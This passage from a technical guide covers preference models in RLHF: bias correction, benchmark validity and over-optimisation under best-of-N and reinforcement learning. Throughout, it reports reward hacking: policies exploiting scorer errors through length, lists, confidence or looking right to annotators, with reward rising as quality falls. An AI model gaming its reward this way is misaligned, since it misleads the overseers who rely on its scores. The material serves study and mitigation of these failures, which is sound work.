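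Fein's team corrects finished preference models without retraining them. They average the network's internal states for padded solutions and for normal ones, and the difference between the two averages gives a direction, p, that represents length. They then remove that direction from the internal state h of every response before scoring it:

h_new = h − (p · h) × p

The length correction narrowed the accuracy gaps caused by padding, and similar corrections reduced the penalty for expressing doubt. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% with the length correction. The team counts this as no meaningful loss, but it would have accepted a drop of up to 5 points, about the spread among the benchmark's top five models. The method failed on sycophancy because it couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or doing other damage.

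### When a correction moves the bias elsewhere

A successful correction for one feature can lead a policy to exploit another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter policy against the Skywork Llama model with a penalty on length:

reward = score − λ × tokens / 100

They ran the training four times at each of three values of the penalty λ. With λ at zero, training did not change the policy's stated confidence or its accuracy on open-ended questions. The table compares the runs without a penalty to those with the largest penalty.

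| | No penalty (λ = 0) | Largest penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong (0.5 = chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, and sycophancy didn't change significantly. Lamparth's team thinks that a length penalty discourages hedging, which preference models already score low, so the policy earns more reward by sounding confident. But confidence rose much less than accuracy fell. Shorter answers also leave less room for reasoning, which could lower accuracy directly.

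The team also proves that no test on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a real correction from a bias that has moved to another feature, even if the true quality of every response is known. They construct four cases with the same corrected preference model and identical test results, but different starting policies. Training improves quality without side effects in the first case and with a side effect in the second. In the third, the bias moves to a new feature, and in the fourth, the correction goes too far and lowers quality. Tests on the fixed set can't predict which will happen because the set doesn't show what each policy will write.

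Of 30 published works on correcting such biases, none reported enough to rule out that the correction had moved the bias instead of removing it. Correlations pooled across prompts can also mislead. When Lamparth's team retested an older length correction on five preference models, the correction cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all prompts. Among responses to the same prompt, however, the four leading models now scored shorter answers higher, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before the correction. Best-of-N compares only responses to the same prompt, so builders should measure the correlation within each prompt.

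A builder who corrects a preference model should therefore use both the old and new versions for best-of-N sampling or a short training run, starting from at least two different policies. The builder should then check the responses for correctness, length, stated confidence and agreement with the user. These checks also help detect over-optimisation, which can occur even if the preference model has not been corrected.

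### When length is a fair sign of quality

A preference model should reward length when the extra words give the user something they need, such as the steps of a calculation. Longer responses can also be more honest. Lamparth's team examined 14,375 AI responses to Reddit posts in which the writer described a conflict and other users judged the writer to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the writer's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after controlling for the model and the post. Explaining to someone why they were wrong may take more words, so a penalty on length could favour flattery.

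A small experiment can show whether a preference model rewards length itself or the qualities that tend to come with it. The builder takes a few hundred good responses, has a language model pad them without adding information, and checks that the content is unchanged. The builder then compares the preference model's scores with people's choices between the original and padded versions. If people prefer the originals but the model scores the padded versions higher, it is using length as a shortcut, and training it on these pairs, labelled with people's choices, can help correct this. If people also prefer the padded versions, the model is predicting their judgements correctly. A builder who still wants shorter answers should then change the instructions to raters or the policy's reward, and check what else changes along with length.

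## Whether benchmark scores predict results in use

A developer who downloads a preference model usually chooses it by its score on a public benchmark. The score measures how well the model ranks responses that somebody else collected, but the developer wants a better policy. How well the score predicts improvement in the policy depends mainly on whether the developer uses the model to select responses or to train the policy.

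### What the main benchmarks contain

Of the three main benchmarks, only Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) contains real human choices. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces PPE, which includes 16,038 votes that 6,120 people cast on Chatbot Arena when comparing responses from 20 chatbots. PPE also has a correctness set, with 32 responses to each of 2,555 exam, mathematics, coding and instruction-following prompts, marked right or wrong using answer keys and test programs.

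Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, deliberately avoided human preferences because they are subjective. Most of their 1,865 prompts come from real users, and each usually has one right response and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. The way they decide what is right varies by category:

- For factual questions, some of the models that wrote the responses had instructions to slip in subtle errors, and two AI judges had to agree on which responses were accurate.
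- For precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u", a program checks whether the response complies.
- For mathematics, the researchers took the most common answer as a first guess and then checked every item by hand.
- For relevance, the wrong responses answer a slightly altered prompt. One prompt asks for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and a wrong response describes its environmental effects.

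The final score weights all six categories equally, although one has 495 prompts and another, precise instructions, has 160. The leading model's 66% on precise instructions therefore has a margin of error of about 7 points.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao et al., 2024) tested whether style makes preference models worse at detecting errors. Its 1,327 prompts each have a right and a wrong response, mostly from the same language model, GPT-4o. Each response comes in three versions: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. In one example, the right response says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong one says it illustrates entanglement. One preference model scored the two responses 4.48 and 4.47, but gave a longer version of the wrong one 4.66. The hard part of the benchmark pairs right responses with wrong ones in a more elaborate style, as in that last comparison.

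Leading models now score high on the two correctness benchmarks. *Skill-RM* (June 2026) reported 85.0 on RewardBench 2 for its own 27-billion-parameter generative model and 84.1 for the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model from 2025. On RM-Bench, the Skywork model scored higher, at 92.8 to 91.5. In 2024, a leading model averaged about 70 on RM-Bench and scored below chance on the hard pairs.

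Human votes are harder to predict. The Skywork model predicted only 77.3% of Chatbot Arena votes, and general chat models do worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best among those that Lai, Huang and colleagues tested in *R-Align* (2026), with 69.8%. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, got only 62.7%, although it did better on RewardBench 2. (They split that benchmark into pairs, so their scores of around 90% aren't comparable with the 85.0 above.) A developer who wants to predict what people choose should therefore give more weight to the PPE votes. But even these describe an average voter. *UXBench Pro* (2026) argues that existing benchmarks mainly measure correctness or general usefulness instead of the preferences of different users. Personalized RewardBench also addresses this gap.

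### Nine policies and 12,190 votes

PPE's developers also had people judge policies trained with different preference models. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine preference models scored them all. For each preference model, the developers paired the response it scored highest on each prompt with a randomly chosen lower-ranked one, then trained a copy of Llama on these pairs by direct preference optimization. The training differed only in which preference model was used. Visitors to Chatbot Arena compared these policies without knowing which was which, and cast 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024.

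The table lists the policies' ratings alongside two measures of the preference models on PPE's harder prompts, which Frick, Li and colleagues published in *Preference Proxy Evaluations*. The first measure is accuracy on individual votes. The second is how closely each preference model's ranking of the 20 chatbots matched the voters' ranking, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Preference model | Accuracy on votes | Match with chatbot ranking | Rating of the trained policy |
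|---|---|---|---|
| Athene, 70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene, 8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2, 7B | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias, 8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM, 8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| None (the starting policy) | – | – | 1178 |
| Skywork Llama, 8B (2024) | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork Gemma, 27B (2024) | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2, 20B | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
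| Nemotron, 340B | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

Four of the nine policies were no better than the starting policy. One of those four was trained with by far the largest preference model. The best policy scored 38 points higher than the starting policy, which corresponds to winning about 55% of comparisons.

Accuracy on human votes was the best predictor of these ratings, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when the team used each model's results in its weakest categories instead of its average. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one subject. Accuracy on the correctness set predicted the ratings less well, though its mathematics questions were the most useful part. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the ratings.

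How closely a preference model matched the chatbot ranking had almost no correlation with the outcome of training. A ranking of chatbots averages thousands of judgements, so many mistakes cancel out, whereas training uses the judgements one pair at a time. The Skywork Gemma model ranked the chatbots almost perfectly but had the lowest accuracy on individual votes, and the policy trained with it did not improve.

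The correlation of 0.77 is based on only nine models, so its 95% interval is wide, from about 0.2 to 0.95. The team had also tried many combinations of measure and subject, so the highest correlation among them is probably overstated. Removing the two Athene models, which several of PPE's authors had helped to build, lowers the correlation between accuracy and rating on the hard prompts in the table from 0.71 to 0.28.

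The experiment also provides little evidence about reinforcement learning. Each policy learned from a fixed set of responses generated by the starting policy, so it could not search for text that the preference model scores too highly.

### Picking responses and training a policy

Malik and colleagues tested best-of-N and reinforcement learning separately. For best-of-N, 113 preference models each picked one of 16 responses to each prompt from an early version of the open model Tulu 3 with 8 billion parameters. The preference models' RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of their picks on seven tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. This was a favourable case, because the team deliberately chose a fairly weak policy. Stronger policies got more of their 16 responses right, so the choice among them mattered less.

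The team used reinforcement learning (PPO) to train the same policy against 17 preference models. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training.

| Preference models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Policy after reinforcement learning | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to the policy, strong | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| Matched to the policy, weak | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 38.0–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 |
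| Same model family, different training prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |
| Built on a different model | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |

The last two columns come from different sets of tests, so figures can be compared only within a column. "Matched" means that the preference model started from a Tulu 3 model and that its training data included the kind of prompts used in reinforcement learning. The weak models were trained on deliberately reversed preferences.

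Among the nine strong matched models, benchmark scores differed by up to almost 19 points with no visible effect on the trained policy. The best policy came from the model with the second-lowest benchmark score, and the correlation between benchmark score and policy performance across the nine is −0.26, indistinguishable from zero. The correlation with best-of-16 performance is 0.71, but it drops to 0.35 without the lowest-scoring model.

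Other benchmarks did no better. Liu and colleagues report that RM-Bench correlates strongly with policy performance after PPO, but among these nine models the correlation is −0.32. The correlation for accuracy on PPE's human votes is 0.12.

The flatness may come partly from the method. Malik's team reported the best intermediate version of each policy across several training settings, which hides any later decline. The tests also measured skills more than people's preferences, so people might have noticed differences that the tests did not detect. Still, the weak preference models did clearly worse, so a developer can use a benchmark to rule out a bad one, but not to predict which of several good ones will train the best policy.

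### Matching the preference model to the policy

The three preference models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores of the 17 and picked the best responses in best-of-16. But the policies trained against them improved by only 0.4 to 2.3 points, while those trained against the strong matched models improved by 5.4 to 6.6. One of the three was trained on the same preference data as most of the matched models, and the policy trained against it still reached only 56.4. The gap remained when the team changed the weight on the KL penalty.

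The two families are closely related, since Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct both come from the Llama 3.1 base model and differ only in later training. Malik's team did not establish why a mismatch between them matters so much, but another of its experiments suggests an explanation, which nobody has tested directly. Preference models ranked responses from their own family slightly higher than other preference models did. This bias has little effect in best-of-16, because all 16 responses come from the same policy. In reinforcement learning, the policy can raise its score by writing more like the preference model's family, whether or not its answers improve.

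The penalty may not always apply. In PPE's experiment, InternLM2's 7-billion-parameter model improved a Llama policy by 26 rating points, while a Skywork model built on Llama 3.1 didn't improve it. That experiment used direct preference optimization, which gives the policy less freedom to drift. The evidence for a penalty in reinforcement learning comes from three preference models and one policy.

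Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a leading model's data and training settings to the base model of their own policy. This costs little if the data is public. Under the earlier assumptions about chips, training an 8-billion-parameter model on 20,000 comparisons costs about $4 in computing.

### Checking the reasons as well as the verdict

A developer can also check a generative preference model's reasons for choosing a response. Lai and colleagues give the example of a user who froze during a presentation. One response comforts the user and then lists advice in bullet points, while the other gives a cold lecture on public speaking anxiety. The preference model correctly picks the first, but the reason it generates is that bullet points are easy to scan. An accuracy test counts this as a success, yet a policy trained on such judgements may learn to add bullet points instead of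 sympathy.

To measure this, the team used Gemini 3 Pro to write reference reasons for each comparison. For HelpSteer3, Gemini wrote them by merging the human annotators' comments. Gemini then checked whether a preference model had named the same deciding factors. The "fidelity score" is the share of comparisons where the preference model got both the verdict and the reasons right.

Researchers trained Qwen3-8B policies by reinforcement learning against seven preference models and averaged each policy's results on eight tests. On HelpSteer3, the preference models' accuracy correlated with those averages at 0.37, while the fidelity score correlated at 0.95.

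One preference model, RRM-32B, accounts for most of that contrast. It had almost the same accuracy on HelpSteer3 as Qwen3-14B (74.7% and 74.1%), but gave the wrong reasons for 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. The policy trained against RRM-32B got much worse even as its reward kept rising, while the policy trained against Qwen3-14B improved. Among the other six preference models, the correlations are 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for fidelity. Checking the reasons therefore identified RRM-32B as the problem, but added little to the comparison of the others.

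With seven models, the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.37 runs from about −0.5 to 0.9, so accuracy could be a good predictor or a useless one. Lai's team had also trained two of the seven models to match reference reasons from Gemini, so those models' high fidelity scores are less surprising. No human judges compared the policies. The method is still a sensible check, and a developer can do a small version by reading the reasons for 50 correct verdicts.

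### Why equal accuracy can give unequal training

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between them. Suppose a policy writes four kinds of answer to the question about keeping basil alive, each a quarter of the time. Two preference models score these answers and a string of random words that the policy never writes.

| Answer | Score from model A | Score from model B |
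|---|---|---|
| Explains light, water and pruning | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Explains light and water | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Gives vague encouragement | −0.5 | −0.05 |
| Says to keep the roots soaked | −1.0 | −0.10 |
| Random words | −3.0 | −3.0 |

Both models rank every pair correctly, so both have 100% accuracy and would pick the same answer in best-of-N. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the push towards an answer is its probability times the amount by which its score exceeds the policy's average, which is zero here for both models. The push towards the best answer is therefore 0.25 × 1.0 = 0.25 with model A and 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 with model B. At first, the policy needs about ten times as many training steps with model B to improve by the same amount.

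*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* makes this argument in terms of variance, the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. The variance over the answers the policy writes is 0.625 for model A and 0.00625 for model B. The paper proves that a policy improves slowly when this variance is low, however accurate the preference model is.

The paper also tests the idea on a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, using another preference model in place of human judges. It compares six preference models. Five differed in how many of their training comparisons used the policy's own responses. The sixth was artificial, with a perfect ranking and compressed scores. The table shows four of the six.

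| Training comparisons from the policy | Accuracy on other models' responses | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 63% | 66% | 0.63 |
| 50% | 76% | 64% | 0.56 |
| None | 76% | 59% | 0.31 |
| Artificial model | 100% | 100% | 0.11 |

After one pass through the prompts, the policy's real improvement correlated at 0.83 with variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The negative correlation is partly due to the artificial model, so it doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. An average of variance and accuracy predicted improvement best, at 0.94. High variance alone isn't enough. In a second experiment with public preference models, scores rose the most under the model with the highest variance, but that model was inaccurate and the policies did not improve by a corresponding amount. The best preference model also differed between policies.

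Rescaling the scores can fix part of the problem. GRPO, a common training algorithm, divides the scores for each prompt by their standard deviation, which would give each of the four basil answers the same score under model A as under model B. But if a model gives nearly equal scores because it can't distinguish the answers, rescaling also magnifies its errors.

Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, point out that training generally makes a response rarer if it scores below the policy's average. Suppose the average is 1.0 and a preference model gives a good response 0.2 and a worse one 0.6. The order is wrong, but neither response will become more common, so the mistake usually does little harm. A mistake can even help when a policy often writes mediocre answers and rarely writes excellent ones. Accurate scores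 for the mediocre answers can keep the policy writing them for a long time, while scores that are too low move it away from them sooner.

Shang and colleagues therefore adjusted accuracy to ignore mistakes where the worse response scores below the policy's average. In tests with 13 preference models and four policies, the adjusted measure usually predicted improvement better than plain accuracy did. But the correlations stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative, and the study again used a preference model in place of human judges.

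### What to test before adopting a model

A developer can use public benchmarks to discard all but the best three or four candidates. The next test is each finalist's accuracy on human comparisons of the policy's own responses, reported by subject to show where it is weak. If the preference model will only be used for best-of-N, the final test is to have each finalist pick from the same sets of 16 responses and ask people to compare the picks. Prompts where the finalists pick the same response need no human judgement.

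Reinforcement learning requires more checks. The developer should first use each promising recipe to retrain a preference model from the policy's own base model. The developer can then sample 16 responses from the policy for each of a few hundred prompts, put the candidates' scores on a common scale, such as a standard deviation of 1 over a shared set of responses, and measure how widely each candidate's scores vary within a prompt. A candidate with a much smaller spread than the others will probably train the policy slowly, unless the algorithm rescales the scores.

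The most informative test is to train a policy briefly against each finalist, using identical settings, and then have people compare the policies blind. The starting policy has to be included in the comparison, since almost half of PPE's trained policies failed to beat the one they started from. Detecting a real win rate of 55% takes about 800 votes for each pair of policies, or $1,200 at $1.50 a vote. If that many votes can't separate two finalists, the developer can choose the one that is cheaper to run.

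## What happens when a policy is trained against the model

Held-out comparisons test a preference model on a fixed set of responses. Training a policy against the model changes the responses, because the policy learns to produce whatever the model scores highly. Some responses score highly because they are good and others because the model overrates them, and training makes both kinds more common.

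A calculation shows how large the second effect can be. Suppose the quality of a policy's responses follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and each score equals quality plus a random error with the same standard deviation. This preference model orders 75% of random pairs correctly, a good result on most of the datasets above. In best-of-16, the chosen response scores 2.5 above the average, but its quality is only 1.25 above. The other 1.25 is error, because choosing the highest score favours responses whose quality the model overestimates.

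*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* calls this regressional Goodhart, after the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Calibration can correct it, since halving every score in the example gives the right prediction. Quality also keeps rising with the score, but more slowly than the score does.

Quality falls only if the policy reaches responses where higher scores no longer go with higher quality, which the paper calls extremal Goodhart. If longer answers were better throughout the training comparisons, the preference model may keep rewarding length in answers far longer than any an annotator saw. Held-out accuracy does not detect this problem because the test set contains no such answers.

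### The split test

Bai and colleagues found a way to watch for over-optimisation without going back to people. A builder can follow the same procedure:

1. Divide the comparisons into two halves, keeping each conversation whole.
2. Train one preference model on each half. Call them the training model and the test model.
3. Have both models score a shared set of several thousand responses, and subtract each model's average from all its scores. This gives the two a common zero point.
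4. Train the policy against the training model only.
5. At regular intervals, have both models score the policy's new responses, and plot the two averages.
6. Look for the point where the training model's average pulls away from the test model's. From there on, the policy is gaining score from errors that only the training model makes.

Bai's team ran this experiment with seven sizes of policy, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The two averages agreed closely until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples, after which the test model's average was lower. Larger preference models were more robust. When the team trained small policies against equally small preference models, the 52-billion-parameter preference model eventually gave their responses low scores. The team capped responses at 32 tokens in these runs, so the policies could gain little score by padding. With longer responses,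 the averages could diverge sooner.

Halving the data lowers accuracy by about one point, according to the team's own formula with natural logarithms. The more serious weakness is that the test detects only errors the two models don't share. Both halves come from the same workers, with the same instructions and habits. If those workers prefer answers with dead links, both models will score such answers higher, and their averages will rise together. Bai's team acknowledged that shared failures made these experiments inconclusive.

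The two models also started from the same pretrained network. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) argue in *Helping or Herding?* that this may have understated the problem. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and trained five preference models from each copy. On ordinary held-out data, accuracy barely differed between the 25 models of a given size and task. Their scores differed much more on responses selected by best-of-N using one of the models. Models built on the same pretrained copy as the one used for selection gave these responses much higher scores than models built on other copies did. The same gap appeared in larger models. Scores diverged further as a policy was trained by reinforcement learning.

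The amount of over-optimisation measured also depended on the final judge. It was lower with a large T5 preference model trained on the same comparisons than with PaLM 2, a general language model that had not been trained on them.

Preference models built on different model families also have different biases. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading preference models built on Llama or Gemma by having them score every possible one-token answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Gemma models tended to favour words about relationships, such as "love", while the Llama models tended to favour words about individual achievement and freedom. The difference persisted when the researchers trained both kinds on identical preference data. One-word answers are very different from ordinary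 responses, but a split test with two Llama models would miss any bias that both inherit from Llama.

A builder should therefore start the test model from a different base model than the training model. This does not remove errors in the labels, which only new human judgements can expose.

### Predicted and actual preference

Bai's team had crowdworkers compare snapshots of the policy from different stages of training, and turned their choices into Elo ratings. It then converted the preference model's average scores into Elo points for comparison. The Elo ratings from crowdworkers' choices rose during training, but considerably less than the preference model had predicted.

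To find out why, the team measured the improvement in four ways:

| Measurement | Conversations | How the team got the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Score during training | Held-out prompts | The preference model's average score |
| Score on the crowdworkers' data | Those from the human test | The preference model's average score |
| The preference model's picks | Those from the human test | The model chooses a winner in each comparison |
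| The crowdworkers' choices | Those from the human test | People choose a winner in each comparison |

Much of the discrepancy was between the first two rows. On held-out prompts, the policy wrote only the last response in a conversation that other models had produced. In the human test, the competing snapshots also wrote every earlier model turn, and workers steered the conversation as they liked. The policy improved less on these conversations even by the preference model's own scores, so part of the error came from measuring the policy on a different kind of conversation.

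Another possible cause is that score gaps don't add up as the Bradley-Terry formula assumes. If snapshot C leads B by 2 and B leads A by 2, the implied gap of 4 between C and A could be too large even if both smaller gaps are well calibrated. The third row shows the result of ignoring the size of the gaps and keeping only which response the model prefers. This made little difference, so exaggerated gaps were probably not the main problem.

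The remaining gap between the last two rows comes from disagreement between the preference model and people about which response is better. Some of this is real error by the preference model, but the comparison overstates that error. If people preferred the new snapshot's response 60% of the time on every prompt, a perfect preference model would score that response higher every time, and a rating based on those scores would be far too high.

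Developers can repeat the easiest part of this analysis on any human test by saving the conversations and scoring them with the preference model. If the model predicts a smaller gain on these conversations than it did during training, the training prompts need to look more like real use.

### A large model in place of people

Human tests are too expensive to repeat at every stage of training. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* instead used a "gold" preference model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton used to train "proxy" preference models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. As optimisation continued, the gold score rose, levelled off and fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

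The natural scale for this curve is the square root of the KL divergence. Bai's team had already noticed that the score rises roughly linearly on that scale. They explained that when a policy changes slightly, its average score changes in proportion to the size of the change, but its KL divergence grows with the square of that size. Doubling the gain in score therefore takes about four times the divergence.

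With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas describe the gold score's gain:

best-of-N: gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × log d)

The coefficient α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast that improvement slows and then reverses. Both depend on the preference model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-N and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning.

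For best-of-N, the divergence follows from the number of samples. It is log N − (N − 1)/N, using natural logarithms. With invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the formula gives:

| N | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.99 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 1.16 |

Sixteen samples already achieve about four-fifths of the possible gain. Beyond 1,400, extra samples make the chosen response worse.

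The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using runs of up to 1,000 samples, then tested it at 60,000, where it still predicted the gold score well. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score held up further from the starting policy. Training the proxy on more comparisons also raised the gold score, but the researchers found no simple rule relating α and β to the number of comparisons. The gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for both policy sizes they tested.

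The formulas can't convert a safe KL divergence for best-of-N into one for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence for the same improvement, partly because a policy can change in many ways unrelated to quality.

### How far a given number of comparisons can take a policy

The square-root law from Aouad and colleagues supplied the missing rule for data in 2026. Its full form also includes K, the KL budget. With M comparisons, the best achievable gain grows roughly as:

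√min(log M, K)

The policy is limited by the number of compared responses that suit the prompt, and also by the KL budget. With a budget of K, a policy can do about as well as, but no better than, picking the best of e^K random responses (about 20 for K = 3), even with the quality of every response known. The smaller of these two pools limits how good the best pick can be, so the earlier bound becomes σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))), where σ is the standard deviation of quality and p is the share of responses that suit the prompt.

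Suppose a builder with a large KL budget goes from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000. The natural logarithm of M rises from 10.3 to 12.6, and the square root of 12.6/10.3 is 1.11, so ten times the labels raises the limit on the gain by about 11%. The full bound rises by more, 17%, if only 1% of the responses suit a given prompt. With K fixed at 5, the extra comparisons wouldn't raise the limit in either case, although they could help the policy get closer to it.

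This curve flattens where the 2022 curves fall. It describes the best possible use of the data, whereas the older formulas describe what happens when a builder keeps optimising against one imperfect model. Once the data gives no further guidance, a policy trained to make the best use of it would stop changing, while further optimisation against the model's score makes a policy worse.

Aouad's team ran a best-of-N experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people, and the results supported the data part of the law for all three sizes of proxy. Without label noise, the square root of log M explained at least 97% of the variation in the peak gold scores. The pattern was the same under "tilting", an idealised form of reinforcement learning that gives extra weight to high-scoring responses in a fixed sample. But the team found each peak using the gold score. A builder without a gold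 model has to guess where the peak is, and will usually gain less.

The theory partly guides that guess. The KL budget should grow in step with log(pM), so ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more units of divergence, or roughly ten times as many samples in best-of-N.

It doesn't give a number at which to stop, because nobody knows p for a real project and the pool argument assumes that all of the policy's divergence goes into improving quality. Ordinary reinforcement learning is much less efficient. A divergence of 30 therefore doesn't mean that a project with 30,000 comparisons has trained its policy too far, even though log M is only 10.3.

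### What a simulated human cannot show

All these curves measure agreement with another neural network. The 2022 paper notes that its setting leaves out the mismatch between the labels and what people want. Christiano's group had run into this problem with a simulated robot hand that learned to appear to grasp a ball. A policy that learns to look right to annotators would earn a high gold score if the gold model had learned from those annotators' labels.

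The gold model can also fail in the same way as the proxy. It learned from a limited set of comparisons, and a heavily trained policy may write text unlike any of them. A fall in the gold model's score is good evidence that the two models' scores have diverged, but people might have disliked the responses much earlier, or disliked them less than the fall implies. Human raters also change their minds and disagree with one another, and reversing some of the gold model's labels at random only weakly imitates this.

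The general shape of the curves is probably a better guide than their coefficients. The decline also happens when people are the judges, as it did with OpenAI's summaries, which got worse when the policy was trained too far against the preference model.

### Stopping early

The simplest remedy is to stop training before quality declines. Raising the KL penalty has much the same effect. In the 2022 experiments, the penalty made the gold score level off earlier but didn't improve quality at any given divergence. The researchers warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

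A penalty strong enough to prevent over-optimisation can also prevent useful learning. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained policies with 1.4 billion parameters against a single preference model. They needed a penalty of 0.2 to eliminate over-optimisation, and this noticeably reduced the policies' final quality.

If the builder saves snapshots during training, they don't need to choose the right penalty in advance. The builder trains past the expected peak and uses the split test to choose four snapshots, with one from before the two averages diverge, one from about that point and two from later. People then compare each snapshot with the starting policy. At 800 votes per comparison and $1.50 a vote, this costs $4,800. The builder keeps the snapshot that people like best, which may not be the last one or the one with the highest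 score.

### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of preference models that score every response together. The hope is that a response which fools one of them won't fool the others. Coste's team compared three ways to combine the scores: take the average, take the lowest, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the average. These invented scores from five models show the difference:

| Response | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
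|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 2.0, 1.8, 2.2, 1.9, 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Weak answer that fools one model | 1.2, 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 6.8 | 2.2 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| False answer that fools all five | 3.0, 3.1, 2.9, 3.2, 2.8 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.0 |

The average falls for the weak answer, while the two cautious rules reject it. All three rules choose the false answer.

Coste's team used a simulated human and reversed 25% of its labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. The five models in each ensemble differed only in their random seed during fine-tuning. In best-of-N with up to 12,500 samples, the team saw no over-optimisation under either cautious rule, though plain averaging over-optimised when the labels were noisy. Compared with a single model, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 75% with noisy labels and 30% with clean ones. In reinforcement learning, the cautious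 rules also needed a small KL penalty to prevent over-optimisation, but 0.01 was enough, a twentieth of what the single model required.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion with preference models trained on human comparisons. They used the models to choose summaries by best-of-N, then used a larger preference model to compare the chosen summaries with the starting policy's. The chosen summaries won 90% of the time with an ensemble of five models from different pretraining runs, 87.3% with five models that shared a pretraining run, and 85.3% on average with single models. In reinforcement learning, over-optimisation was also mildest with the ensemble from different pretraining runs.

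The ensemble's members still shared some mistakes, and the policies' outputs came to reflect them. About 8% of responses in the helpfulness data were lists, but after training against the ensemble, roughly half of the policy's responses were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. Policies trained for factual accuracy learned to write short summaries with few numbers, which leaves less to get wrong.

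Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much shared mistakes limit the benefit. If J models have errors of equal variance and an average correlation of ρ between them, the variance of the averaged error is:

variance of one model's error × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

Averaging five models with a correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance to 60% of a single model's. Two fully independent models would reduce it to 50%, which even a thousand models with that correlation couldn't reach.

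They also prove that the models' scores alone can't reveal a shared error. If all five models score a response 3, its true quality might be 3, or it might be 1 with every score 2 points too high. The scores are identical in both cases, so low disagreement doesn't prove safety. Detecting the error takes outside evidence, such as a human judgement or a verified answer.

In their test on school mathematics problems, an ensemble of five judges picked correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). The ensemble reduced exaggerated scores more clearly than it improved the picks, and no elaborate weighting beat the plain average. However, the policy solved only 3% of the problems per attempt, so the test had little power to detect differences between the rules. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar limit in longer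 training, where several evaluators gave a smoother reward than one, but accuracy on mathematics eventually fell while the reward kept rising.

Where answers can be checked, using a program to check them protects against exploitation better than adding more preference models. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that such checkers resisted exploitation best, ahead of generative preference models that were given the correct answer.

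For open-ended requests, an ensemble is still affordable. Under the earlier computing assumptions, scoring a million responses costs about $165 with five 8-billion-parameter models, compared with $33 with one. The models' scores need a common zero point for each prompt before they can be combined by a rule such as taking the lowest, so Eisenstein's team added a small penalty in training that kept the two scores in each pair centred on zero.

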